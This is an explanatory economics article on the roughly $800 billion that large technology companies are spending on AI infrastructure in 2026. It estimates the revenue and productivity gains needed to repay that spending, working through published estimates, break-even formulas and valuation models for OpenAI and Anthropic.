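# Will AI transform the economy, and how large must its productivity gains be to justify current spending?

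## What is being spent on AI, and what would count as transformative?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to write text and computer code, answer questions or carry out longer tasks on a computer. Training the strongest systems and running them for millions of users requires data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Five American technology companies will spend roughly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, most of it for AI. The same five spent $150 billion in 2023.

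AI so far earns much less than it costs to build. Whether the builders get their money back depends largely on how much more people and firms can produce with AI. The size of that gain also bears on the much older economic question of how far a new technology raises living standards.

### Who spends, and on what

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting equipment and buildings. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and, in some counts, Oracle. They use some of this equipment for their own products and rent out the rest.

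AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models, sell access to them, and rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, often committing years ahead. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists commitments by OpenAI to 2 gigawatts and by Anthropic to 5 gigawatts of computing on Amazon's own Trainium chips among the contracts behind Amazon's expansion. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Developers record this rent as a running cost rather than capex, and adding it to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same machines twice.

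Smaller data-centre companies, including CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, also build capacity and rent it out, partly to the hyperscalers. These companies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025 by Wachter and Wachter's count, in addition to the hyperscalers' spending.

Most of the money goes to computing equipment. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure, and buildings the other 35%, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of these companies' accounts. The servers generally have useful lives of six years, and the buildings seven to forty. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese news report on the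 company's results. Most of this spending therefore has to pay for itself within a few years.

### The yearly totals

Wachter and Wachter took the figures for 2022 to 2025 from company filings. They based the 2026 figures mainly on forecasts the companies made in the first half of that year, and estimated the 2027 figures themselves from contracts and leases the companies have disclosed.

| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP |
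|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

(Microsoft's and Oracle's columns follow their financial years, which end in June and May.)

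The 2026 row is already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon spent $78.7 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, more than double what it spent a year earlier, and Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that this equalled 40% of its revenue. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and Meta spent $34.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

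The four companies' forecasts to investors for all of 2026 total $720–740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January, their forecasts totaled about $640 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Oracle gives no calendar-year figure, but adding the $65 billion in the table brings the total for all five to around $800 billion.

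Small differences between published spending totals usually come from accounting. For example, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's call with investors, puts the company's third-quarter spending at $75.9 billion. Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion also includes finance leases, which are long rental contracts that work much like buying on instalments.

Nobody has published firm plans for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports a forecast by the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, which adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four. The highest forecast comes from the market-research firm TrendForce, which expects $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion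 in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce includes four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) alongside the five American ones. Much of the difference between these forecasts therefore comes from which companies they include.

Growth in spending also overstates growth in computing capacity, because equipment has become more expensive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cost of memory chips was the main reason the company raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) also lists equipment costs among the reasons for TrendForce's rising forecast.

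### How much of it is for AI

The totals above cover the companies' whole capital budgets. Amazon's budget includes warehouses, robots and satellites, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for about 65% of the company's spending in the third quarter ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion). Even that division has many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Most of the growth in spending, however, is for AI. Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, an increase that "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".

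Subtracting what the five companies spent before the boom, about $150 billion a year, leaves roughly $650 billion for AI in 2026. This estimate could be too high, because ordinary spending has probably grown since 2022, or too low, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI. Headline figures for "AI spending" often include ordinary spending too. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that big technology companies would spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026, but four of them were then planning to spend close to that much on everything.

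The AI boom is large by historical standards relative to the size of the economy. Wachter and Wachter put forecast 2026 spending at 2.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the late-1990s telecommunications boom. Their ratio somewhat overstates the AI boom because it divides worldwide spending by US output and includes non-AI spending. Subtracting the $150 billion non-AI baseline lowers the ratio to about 1.9%, still above the telecom peak.

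Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects $10.3 trillion of US AI infrastructure investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Barber (2026) points out in *The $10 Trillion AI Bet* that this would exceed the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. The projection includes power systems as well as data centres and computing equipment.

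McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that US data-centre investment tripled in the three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because other kinds of investment fell. Wells attributes nearly 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, and Wachter and Wachter attribute about one-fifth of growth in the last quarter of that year to it. Neither figure shows that AI is paying off, because a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody ever finds a good use for it.

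### Output per hour, and where its growth comes from

In the long run, living standards depend mainly on productivity, which economists measure in more than one way. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when the same hours and the same equipment produce more. Capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked, raises labour productivity without raising TFP.

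Suppose the staff of an insurance office work 400 hours a week and settle 1,200 claims, three an hour. A year later they settle 1,260 claims in the same 400 hours, or 3.15 an hour. Labour productivity has risen by 5%. Over the same year the office has also installed 10% more equipment. To work out how much of the improvement the equipment explains, economists multiply its growth by capital's share of income, the part of all earnings that goes to the owners of equipment and buildings. The reasoning is that in a competitive market capital earns roughly what it contributes. With a share of 30%, the extra equipment accounts for 10% × 0.3, or 3 points of the 5. The other 2 points are TFP growth. In general:

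growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour)

TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it picks up better software and better organisation, and any errors of measurement too.

The distinction matters for AI because a data-centre boom almost automatically raises capital per hour worked. Labour productivity would rise even if the new machines were no better than the old ones, but the rise would come from investment, and the country would have to keep investing to maintain it as the chips wore out. Forecasts of TFP and labour productivity therefore measure different things, although public debate often treats them as the same.

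### Three sizes of effect

Raising yearly growth from 2%, roughly the historical rate for US output per person, to 3% would make an economy about 10% larger after ten years than if growth had stayed at 2%. It would grow 34% over the decade instead of 22%. For the United States, whose 2026 GDP Wachter and Wachter put at about $31.5 trillion, the difference would be about $3.9 trillion of output in the tenth year alone, before inflation.

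Predictions about AI differ widely, so this section sorts them by size. A small effect adds a few tenths of a percentage point or less to annual growth. A large ordinary technology adds about one point a year for a decade. A transformation raises growth to several times its historical rate. The table starts each case from 2% growth and uses 0.3 points for the small effect and a tripling of growth for the transformation.

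| Yardstick | Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 100) | Gain over no AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 2.0% | 122 | – |
| Small effect | 2.3% | 126 | 3% |
| Large ordinary technology | 3.0% | 134 | 10% |
| Transformation | 6.0% | 179 | 47% |

At 2% a year, output takes about 35 years to double. At 6% it takes about twelve.

Published estimates span this whole scale. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to raise TFP by less than 0.55% in total over ten years, as Wells reports. That is about a twentieth of a point a year, well inside the small category. Wachter and Wachter estimate how productive companies must expect AI to become to justify spending on this scale, and find additional US growth of between 5 and 58 percentage points in total by 2030. The low end is a little over one point a year, about what a large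 ordinary technology would deliver, and the high end would be transformative by any definition. This range reflects only what investors would have to believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

### From spending to productivity

The amount spent on AI determines its break-even revenue, the yearly sales needed to run the data centres, replace their chips and give investors a return. Current AI sales fall well short of it. Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth at least its price to them. Some of their payments may replace spending on older software or on advertising elsewhere, which repays the builders without adding to national output. The rest has to come from a real productivity gain, and the smallest gain that would support the sales can be calculated from their size.

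That required gain can then be compared with the gain economists expect and what firms have measured so far. AI could repay its investors while adding no more to growth than a large but ordinary technology would. It could also transform the economy and still disappoint its investors, if competition between sellers drove down prices and left most of the benefit with customers.

The timing of the gains also matters. A server bought in 2026 will be near the end of its six-year life in 2032. If the productivity gains arrive in 2035, they may be as large as optimists hope, but newer machines will generate the revenue, and a company that borrowed to buy the 2026 servers will have had to pay its lenders in the meantime.

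## How much revenue would repay the spending?

Break-even revenue must cover running costs such as power and staff, the replacement of equipment, and the cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors require. A single yearly charge, calculated like a loan repayment, covers both replacement and return.

### The charge for equipment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose that everything they buy earns money for five years and that investors want 10% a year. The charge is then the repayment on a five-year loan of $730 billion at 10%, which comes to $193 billion a year. In the first year interest takes $73 billion of the payment, and the other $120 billion cuts the debt to $610 billion. Interest in the second year is only $61 billion, so more of the same payment goes towards the debt, and the fifth payment clears it. In general:

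yearly charge = amount spent × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the useful life in years. With a 10% return and a five-year life, the multiplier is 0.264. Shortening the life to three years raises the multiplier to 0.402 and the charge to $294 billion.

| Yearly charge on $730 billion, $ billions | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% return | 268 | 169 | 144 |
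| 10% return | 294 | 193 | 168 |
| 15% return | 320 | 218 | 193 |

Useful life affects the charge more than the required return does. Cutting useful life from five years to three raises the charge by about half, while raising the return from 10% to 15% adds only 13%. How long AI chips stay worth running is disputed.

Treating all the spending as five-year equipment somewhat overstates the charge, because buildings last longer. If buildings made up 35% of the spending, roughly their share at Alphabet, and lasted twenty years, the charge at 10% would fall from $193 billion to $155 billion.

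These figures are for one year's purchases. Companies that together spend $730 billion every year have five years' worth of equipment running from the fifth year on, and need five times $193 billion, or about $960 billion a year. Of that, $730 billion replaces the equipment that wears out each year and about $230 billion is the investors' return. If equipment lasted three years, the total would be a little lower, about $880 billion, but it would have to come from only three years' worth of equipment, so each dollar of installed equipment would have to bring in 40 cents a year instead of 26.

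### Running costs

Power is the most visible running cost, but it costs far less than the equipment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centres of all kinds will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. At an assumed price of seven cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost $67 billion.

The AI developers' own costs are harder to estimate. They pay researchers, engineers and sales staff, and they use a large part of their computing capacity to train new models. Capacity used for training earns nothing from customers at the time, so the capacity that serves customers has to earn enough to cover the cost of both.

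Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that running costs take a fixed share of revenue:

break-even revenue = yearly charge ÷ (1 − running costs' share of revenue)

If running costs take half of all sales, the revenue needed rises from $960 billion to about $1.9 trillion. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from different assumptions about this share.

### Four published estimates

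David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known early calculation in June 2024. Analysts expected sales at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to reach a yearly pace of about $150 billion by the end of that year. Cahn doubled that figure because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre once buildings, energy and backup power are counted. He doubled it again to give whoever sells the computing a 50% margin, which put the required revenue at $600 billion a year. He then subtracted generous estimates of the large technology companies' AI sales and found a gap of about $500 billion.

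Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in April 2026, the first of its 2027 financial year, according to figures that Wang and Chen cite. That is a pace of $301 billion a year. Cahn's method multiplies this by four, which puts the revenue needed to repay the spending at about $1.2 trillion. The method allows nothing for the cost of capital beyond the 50% margin, and it leaves out chips from other makers, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

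In November 2025, analysts at JPMorgan Chase estimated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to return 10%. They equated this to roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user. The figure looks modest next to Cahn's, given how much more the builders had spent by then, in large part because it assumes the revenue continues indefinitely. Discounted at 10%, $650 billion a year forever is worth $6.5 trillion today, while the same amount for five years is worth about $2.5 trillion. Chips bought in 2026 will not still be producing revenue in 2046, so replacing them would require additional revenue unless the investment total already includes replacements.

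The consultancy Bain & Company has produced the largest estimates. Its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) projected that demand for AI would require an extra 200 gigawatts of computing worldwide by 2030 and about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Mitchell (2025), in *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*, reports that Bain calculated that this annual spending would require $2 trillion of new cloud revenue. Bain estimated that revenue would still fall $800 billion a year short even if American companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

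Hyperscalers' spending in 2026 passed the level Bain had forecast for 2030, and Bain raised its estimate. It now expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which would require $6 trillion of yearly revenue at the same ratio of revenue to spending (Cooter, 2026, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*). Bain thinks today's consumer and business markets for AI could grow to at most $1.8 trillion by then, which leaves $4.2 trillion to come from new markets such as AI in search, self-driving vehicles, robotics and drug discovery. It thinks most of this value has to come from new products rather than from making employees more productive (Business Standard, 2026, *Bain*).

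The $6 trillion depends heavily on the assumption that capital expenditure equals 25% of revenue. Alphabet's ratio was 40% in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how Bain's estimate changes at other ratios.

| Capex as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in 2031 | Gap after $1.8 trillion from today's markets |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Bain) | $6.0 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| 40% | $3.75 trillion | $1.95 trillion |
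| 50% | $3.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

The break-even formula can help judge which ratio of capex to revenue is reasonable. With steady spending, a five-year life and a 10% return, each dollar of yearly capex must bring in $1.32 of revenue to cover replacement and return. At Bain's ratio, a dollar of capex brings in $4, which leaves about two thirds of revenue for running costs and any profit above the 10% return. At a 50% ratio, it brings in $2, which leaves about a third. That would be tight for a company that also trains its own models, but could be enough for one that mainly rents out machines. Cahn's second doubling amounts to roughly the same 50% ratio.

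Growth in spending also lowers the requirement, because some of the equipment in use in 2031 will have been bought in years when companies spent less. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital expenditure rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If spending climbs smoothly, repaying the purchases of 2027 to 2031 would take about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year before running costs, or $3.2 trillion if running costs take half of revenue. About $3 trillion therefore seems a better central figure than $6 trillion, though it is still far more than current AI revenue.

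### What the AI developers' valuations require

The estimates so far start from what the builders spend. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers started instead from what investors pay for the AI developers. Investors bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and into Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and Peterson calculated how much revenue each company would need in ten years to be worth that much.

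His method, a reverse cash-flow calculation, rests on the idea that a company is worth the cash it will generate, with later cash counting for less. Its formula is:

λ × P = sum over years 1 to 10 of (Rₜ × mₜ ÷ (1 + r)^t) + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ ((r − g) × (1 + r)^10)

P is the valuation, Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate r is the return investors require, and g is the growth rate of cash flow after year ten. The sum is the value of the first ten years of cash flow, and the last term is the value of all later cash flow. The multipliers λ and q equal 1 in the main case. Lowering λ means the business has to justify only part of the price, and lowering q means investors count only part of the value after year ten.

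Revenue starts at each company's announced annual pace ($24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic) and grows by a constant percentage. The cash margin rises linearly from −10% to its mature level. Peterson then solved for R₁₀.

In the main case, investors require a 15% return, the mature margin is 25%, and cash flow grows by 2% a year after year ten. OpenAI then needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. With a 10% required return and a 40% margin, the total falls to $733 billion.

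| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% return, 25% margin | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 15% return, 40% margin | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% return, 40% margin | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |
| Main case, no positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $3.07 trillion |
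| Main case, half the value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

About three quarters of the value in the main case comes from after year ten. For OpenAI, revenue of $1.32 trillion at a 25% margin yields $330 billion of cash in year ten. If that cash then grows by 2% a year, all the cash after year ten is worth $2.59 trillion at that point to an investor who requires a 15% return. Discounting this back ten years at 15% divides it by about four, which leaves $640 billion, or 75% of the $852 billion price. Investors at that price are therefore betting mainly on OpenAI being very profitable after 2036, in a market where customers can switch suppliers and rivals release free models.

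The margin is the other weak point. Peterson's favourable case uses 40%, but he calculates that ServiceNow, a business-software company, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after equipment purchases, and that Accenture, a consulting firm, turned 15.6%. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

Subscriptions alone would not come close to these sums. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in about $53 billion a year. In early 2026 OpenAI had a little over 50 million subscriptions and 9 million seats. Nearly all the rest would have to come from customers who pay by usage, and falling prices can offset growth in what they use. The cloud company Vercel found that the volume of OpenAI text passing through its platform nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value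 of that text at list prices rose by only about 15%. Advertising, drug royalties and stakes in other businesses could fill part of the gap, and Peterson thinks investors may be counting on some of them, but the companies have published too little to estimate how much they would bring in.

He also compares the totals with the size of the market. If people and firms worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56% of it in the main case and 15% in the favourable case. If they spent $2 trillion, the main case would be impossible.

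PitchBook (2026), a company that tracks private investment, estimated that the same Anthropic valuation would require $345–450 billion of revenue by 2030, with gross margins of 40–50%. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before research and other overheads.) Peterson's main case, compressed into five years, would require $815 billion. PitchBook's figure is lower probably because it allows for fast growth after 2030, while Peterson's main case assumes that growth drops to 2% after the five years. Both results are sensitive to costs. PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70–81%.

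Valuations have risen since. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Based on interpolation between the higher valuations that Peterson also tested, the two companies would now need roughly $4.3 trillion of yearly revenue in the main case and $1.1 trillion in the favourable one.

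His study does not show whether the data centres will pay for themselves. A developer could fail to justify its share price and still pay its computing bills in full. The hyperscalers would then recover their money even though the developer's shareholders lost money.

### What AI sells today

Anthropic had run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to an amendment to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying what customers paid for usage over the last 28 days by 13, then adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

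A run-rate projects a company's current pace of sales over a full year, so in a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue already earned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If sales hold at October's pace through December, its revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion.

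OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays reports that existing customers had not increased their spending. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. At the end of September, however, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, about $20 billion more than the later reports imply for that date. The two figures probably count different things, and nobody outside the company can reconcile them.

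The two developers may also record revenue differently. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and the cloud companies kept about 16% of those sales as fees. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. A company that recorded only the amount it received after fees would report less revenue from the same sales.

Adding the two run-rates gives about $131 billion a year. The third-quarter accounts give $108 billion.

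Cloud revenue is much larger, but adding it would count the same money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing, Anthropic and Amazon together report $160 of revenue, although the law firm paid only $100. Amazon's cloud division took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue rose by 103%. Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue came from Anthropic, and many of its other cloud customers do not use AI.

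Some cloud revenue originally came from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that part of what they invest returns to them as cloud sales. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so investors were covering more than half of its costs. Hyperscalers that rent computing to OpenAI get paid only as long as investors keep covering its losses.

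The fairest comparison is therefore between what final customers pay and what the equipment already bought needs to earn. The five hyperscalers spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026, counting forecasts for the rest of this year. Subtracting $150 billion a year for their ordinary business leaves roughly $960 billion for AI. Repaying that over five years with a 10% annual return would take about $250 billion a year, not counting running costs, or $500 billion if running costs take half of revenue. The two largest developers' sales of $131 billion cover about half of the lower figure and a quarter of the higher one.

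The true shortfall is smaller than that, because the $131 billion leaves out several sources of income. Hyperscalers sell their own AI products, rent AI chips directly to other firms, and use AI to sell more advertising. None of them publishes enough data to add up this income without double counting. Also, some of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running.

Sales could catch up quickly or stall. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but the company warns investors that growth in its run-rate will slow, possibly sharply. It has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 2026. Some of these contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Both developers are ahead of Peterson's main case, which put Anthropic's revenue at about $66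 billion by May 2027 and OpenAI's at about $36 billion by March. To reach the revenue in that case, Anthropic would still have to grow by about 35% a year until 2036, and OpenAI by about 42%.

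## How large a productivity gain does that revenue require?

Because customers pay for AI only if it is worth at least its price to them, the required revenue sets a minimum for the benefit. If a tool that costs a business $100 a month is worth $250 to it, the seller keeps 40% of the benefit and the business keeps the rest. The same sum works for all customers together:

benefit to buyers = revenue ÷ s

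Here s is the share of the benefit that sellers receive as revenue.

### The benefit as a share of world output

Revenue of about $2 trillion a year would repay the four largest builders if they kept spending at the 2026 rate and running costs took half of sales. Bain's figure for 2031 is $6 trillion, and $3 trillion is a more plausible middle figure. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output at just over $128 trillion in 2026. Revenue in 2031 will come from a larger economy, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts at $158 trillion.

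The table uses two illustrative values of s, a half and a tenth. The last column spreads the 2031 gain over five years, on top of the growth that would have happened anyway.

| Revenue a year | Sellers keep | Benefit to buyers | Share of 2026 world output | Share of 2031 world output | Extra growth a year, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | half | $4 trillion | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| $2 trillion | a tenth | $20 trillion | 16% | 13% | 2.4 |
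| $3 trillion | half | $6 trillion | 5% | 4% | 0.7 |
| $3 trillion | a tenth | $30 trillion | 23% | 19% | 3.5 |
| $6 trillion | half | $12 trillion | 9% | 8% | 1.5 |
| $6 trillion | a tenth | $60 trillion | 47% | 38% | 6.6 |

If sellers keep half of the productivity gain as revenue, even Bain's $6 trillion requires only somewhat more than the one percentage point a year that a large ordinary technology might add to growth. If they keep a tenth, $2 trillion requires 2.4 points, which would nearly double the 2.6% growth that the IMF expects for the world in 2026 at market exchange rates. The share that sellers keep, s, therefore matters more than whether the builders need $2 trillion or $6 trillion.

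For comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's current combined sales of about $131 billion a year imply a benefit of 0.2% of world output if sellers keep half of it, and 1% if they keep a tenth.

A world average also doesn't show where the gain would have to occur. If American customers supplied half of the $3 trillion in revenue and sellers kept half of the benefit, the benefit inside the United States would be $3 trillion, or 9% of the country's 2026 output, which Voronoi puts at $32.6 trillion.

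### Subtracting what AI uses up

These benefits are gross, because AI uses chips, electricity and skilled staff that could have produced something else. Break-even revenue equals the cost of those resources, including an ordinary return to investors, so the economy's net gain is the benefit minus the revenue. If revenue is $2 trillion and sellers keep half of the benefit, the total benefit is $4 trillion. Subtracting the $2 trillion cost of the resources leaves a net gain of $2 trillion, or about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. If sellers keep a tenth, the total benefit is $20 trillion and the net gain is $18 trillion.

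The effect on GDP lies between the gross and net figures. Suppose that half of the $2 trillion pays for running costs, such as engineers and electricity, and half for equipment. Those engineers and that electricity would otherwise have produced about $1 trillion of other things, so output rises by $3 trillion. Of that, $1 trillion is capital deepening and $2 trillion is TFP. This assumes that the AI equipment comes on top of other investment. If companies pay for it by investing less elsewhere, output rises by less. According to McKinsey, other American investment fell as a share of GDP after 2022.

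*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces how AI sales enter the national accounts. AI services count as consumption when consumers buy them and as intermediate inputs when firms buy them. Intermediate inputs are used to make other products, so GDP leaves them out to avoid counting them twice. If an architect's office pays $100 for AI, the seller's contribution to GDP rises by $100 and the office's falls by $100, unless the office also sells more or spends less on something else.

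The three Bank of Italy economists calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, services from the new American data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building the centres did. Their estimate is based on sales to final users at home and abroad. Sales to American businesses add to GDP only to the extent that those businesses produce more, and businesses account for most of the AI developers' growth.

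GDP leaves out part of the benefit. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 a month to them, GDP includes only the $20.

### How much of the benefit sellers keep

Nobody has measured s for AI. The best-known evidence about earlier technologies comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 he estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of innovation as profit since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their share was about 7% at first and shrank as their advantage wore off.

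Nordhaus's 2.2% is profit above an ordinary return as a share of the benefit left after costs, whereas s is all revenue, including the part that pays for chips and power, as a share of the whole benefit. Using 2.2% for s would therefore be a mistake. It would mean that $2 trillion of revenue required a benefit of $91 trillion, about 70% of world output.

Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $40 to supply, including an ordinary return to investors. The surplus is $60. A seller who keeps 2.2% of it as extra profit charges about $41, so s is 41%. If the cost of supply falls to $5, the surplus grows to $95, a seller who still keeps 2.2% charges about $7, and s falls to 7%. Buyers keep nearly all the surplus in both cases. When competition holds prices close to costs, s depends mainly on the cost of supplying AI relative to its value to buyers.

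Nordhaus's result is therefore less discouraging for builders who only need to break even than for investors who have paid for large profits. He illustrated the danger with the internet companies of the late 1990s. Suppose the "new economy" made up 5% of output, and its productivity growth jumped after 1995 from 5% a year to 15% at no cost. That would at first have added about $75 billion a year in benefits. If the new companies could have kept 90% of the benefit as profit, their value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the rise in the stock market from 1995 to 2000. If they could have kept only 2.2%, their value would have risen by about $150 billion, so investors could have lost most of their money even if they were right about the technology.

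Competition lowers s by pushing down prices. Suppose AI does a task worth $20 to a customer and sellers charge $10, so they keep half the benefit. If rivals push the price down to $2, sellers keep a tenth and need to sell five times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. The table shows the same fivefold increase, from $4 trillion to $20 trillion of benefit.

Peterson describes several pressures of this kind. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and some customers switch between providers of the same open model when prices change. Software that reuses earlier results or sends easy requests to cheaper models also cuts customers' bills. But serving millions of users takes a lot of computing capacity, and training a strong model takes data that is not public, so few companies can compete with the leading ones.

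Lower prices also bring in uses that are worth only slightly more than they cost, which pulls s back up. How far depends on the price elasticity of demand (ε), the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and above 1:

s = 1 − 1/ε

Sellers keep half of the benefit if the elasticity is 2, and a tenth if it is 1.11. In Vercel's figures, OpenAI's volume nearly doubled in a month while spending rose 15%. If lower prices caused all the extra use, the elasticity would be about 1.25 and sellers would keep about a fifth. This evidence is thin because it covers one platform for one month, and some of the growth probably had other causes, which would make both numbers lower. If sellers did keep a fifth, $3 trillion of revenue would require a benefit of $15 trillion, or about 1.8 percentage points of extra world growth a year for five years.

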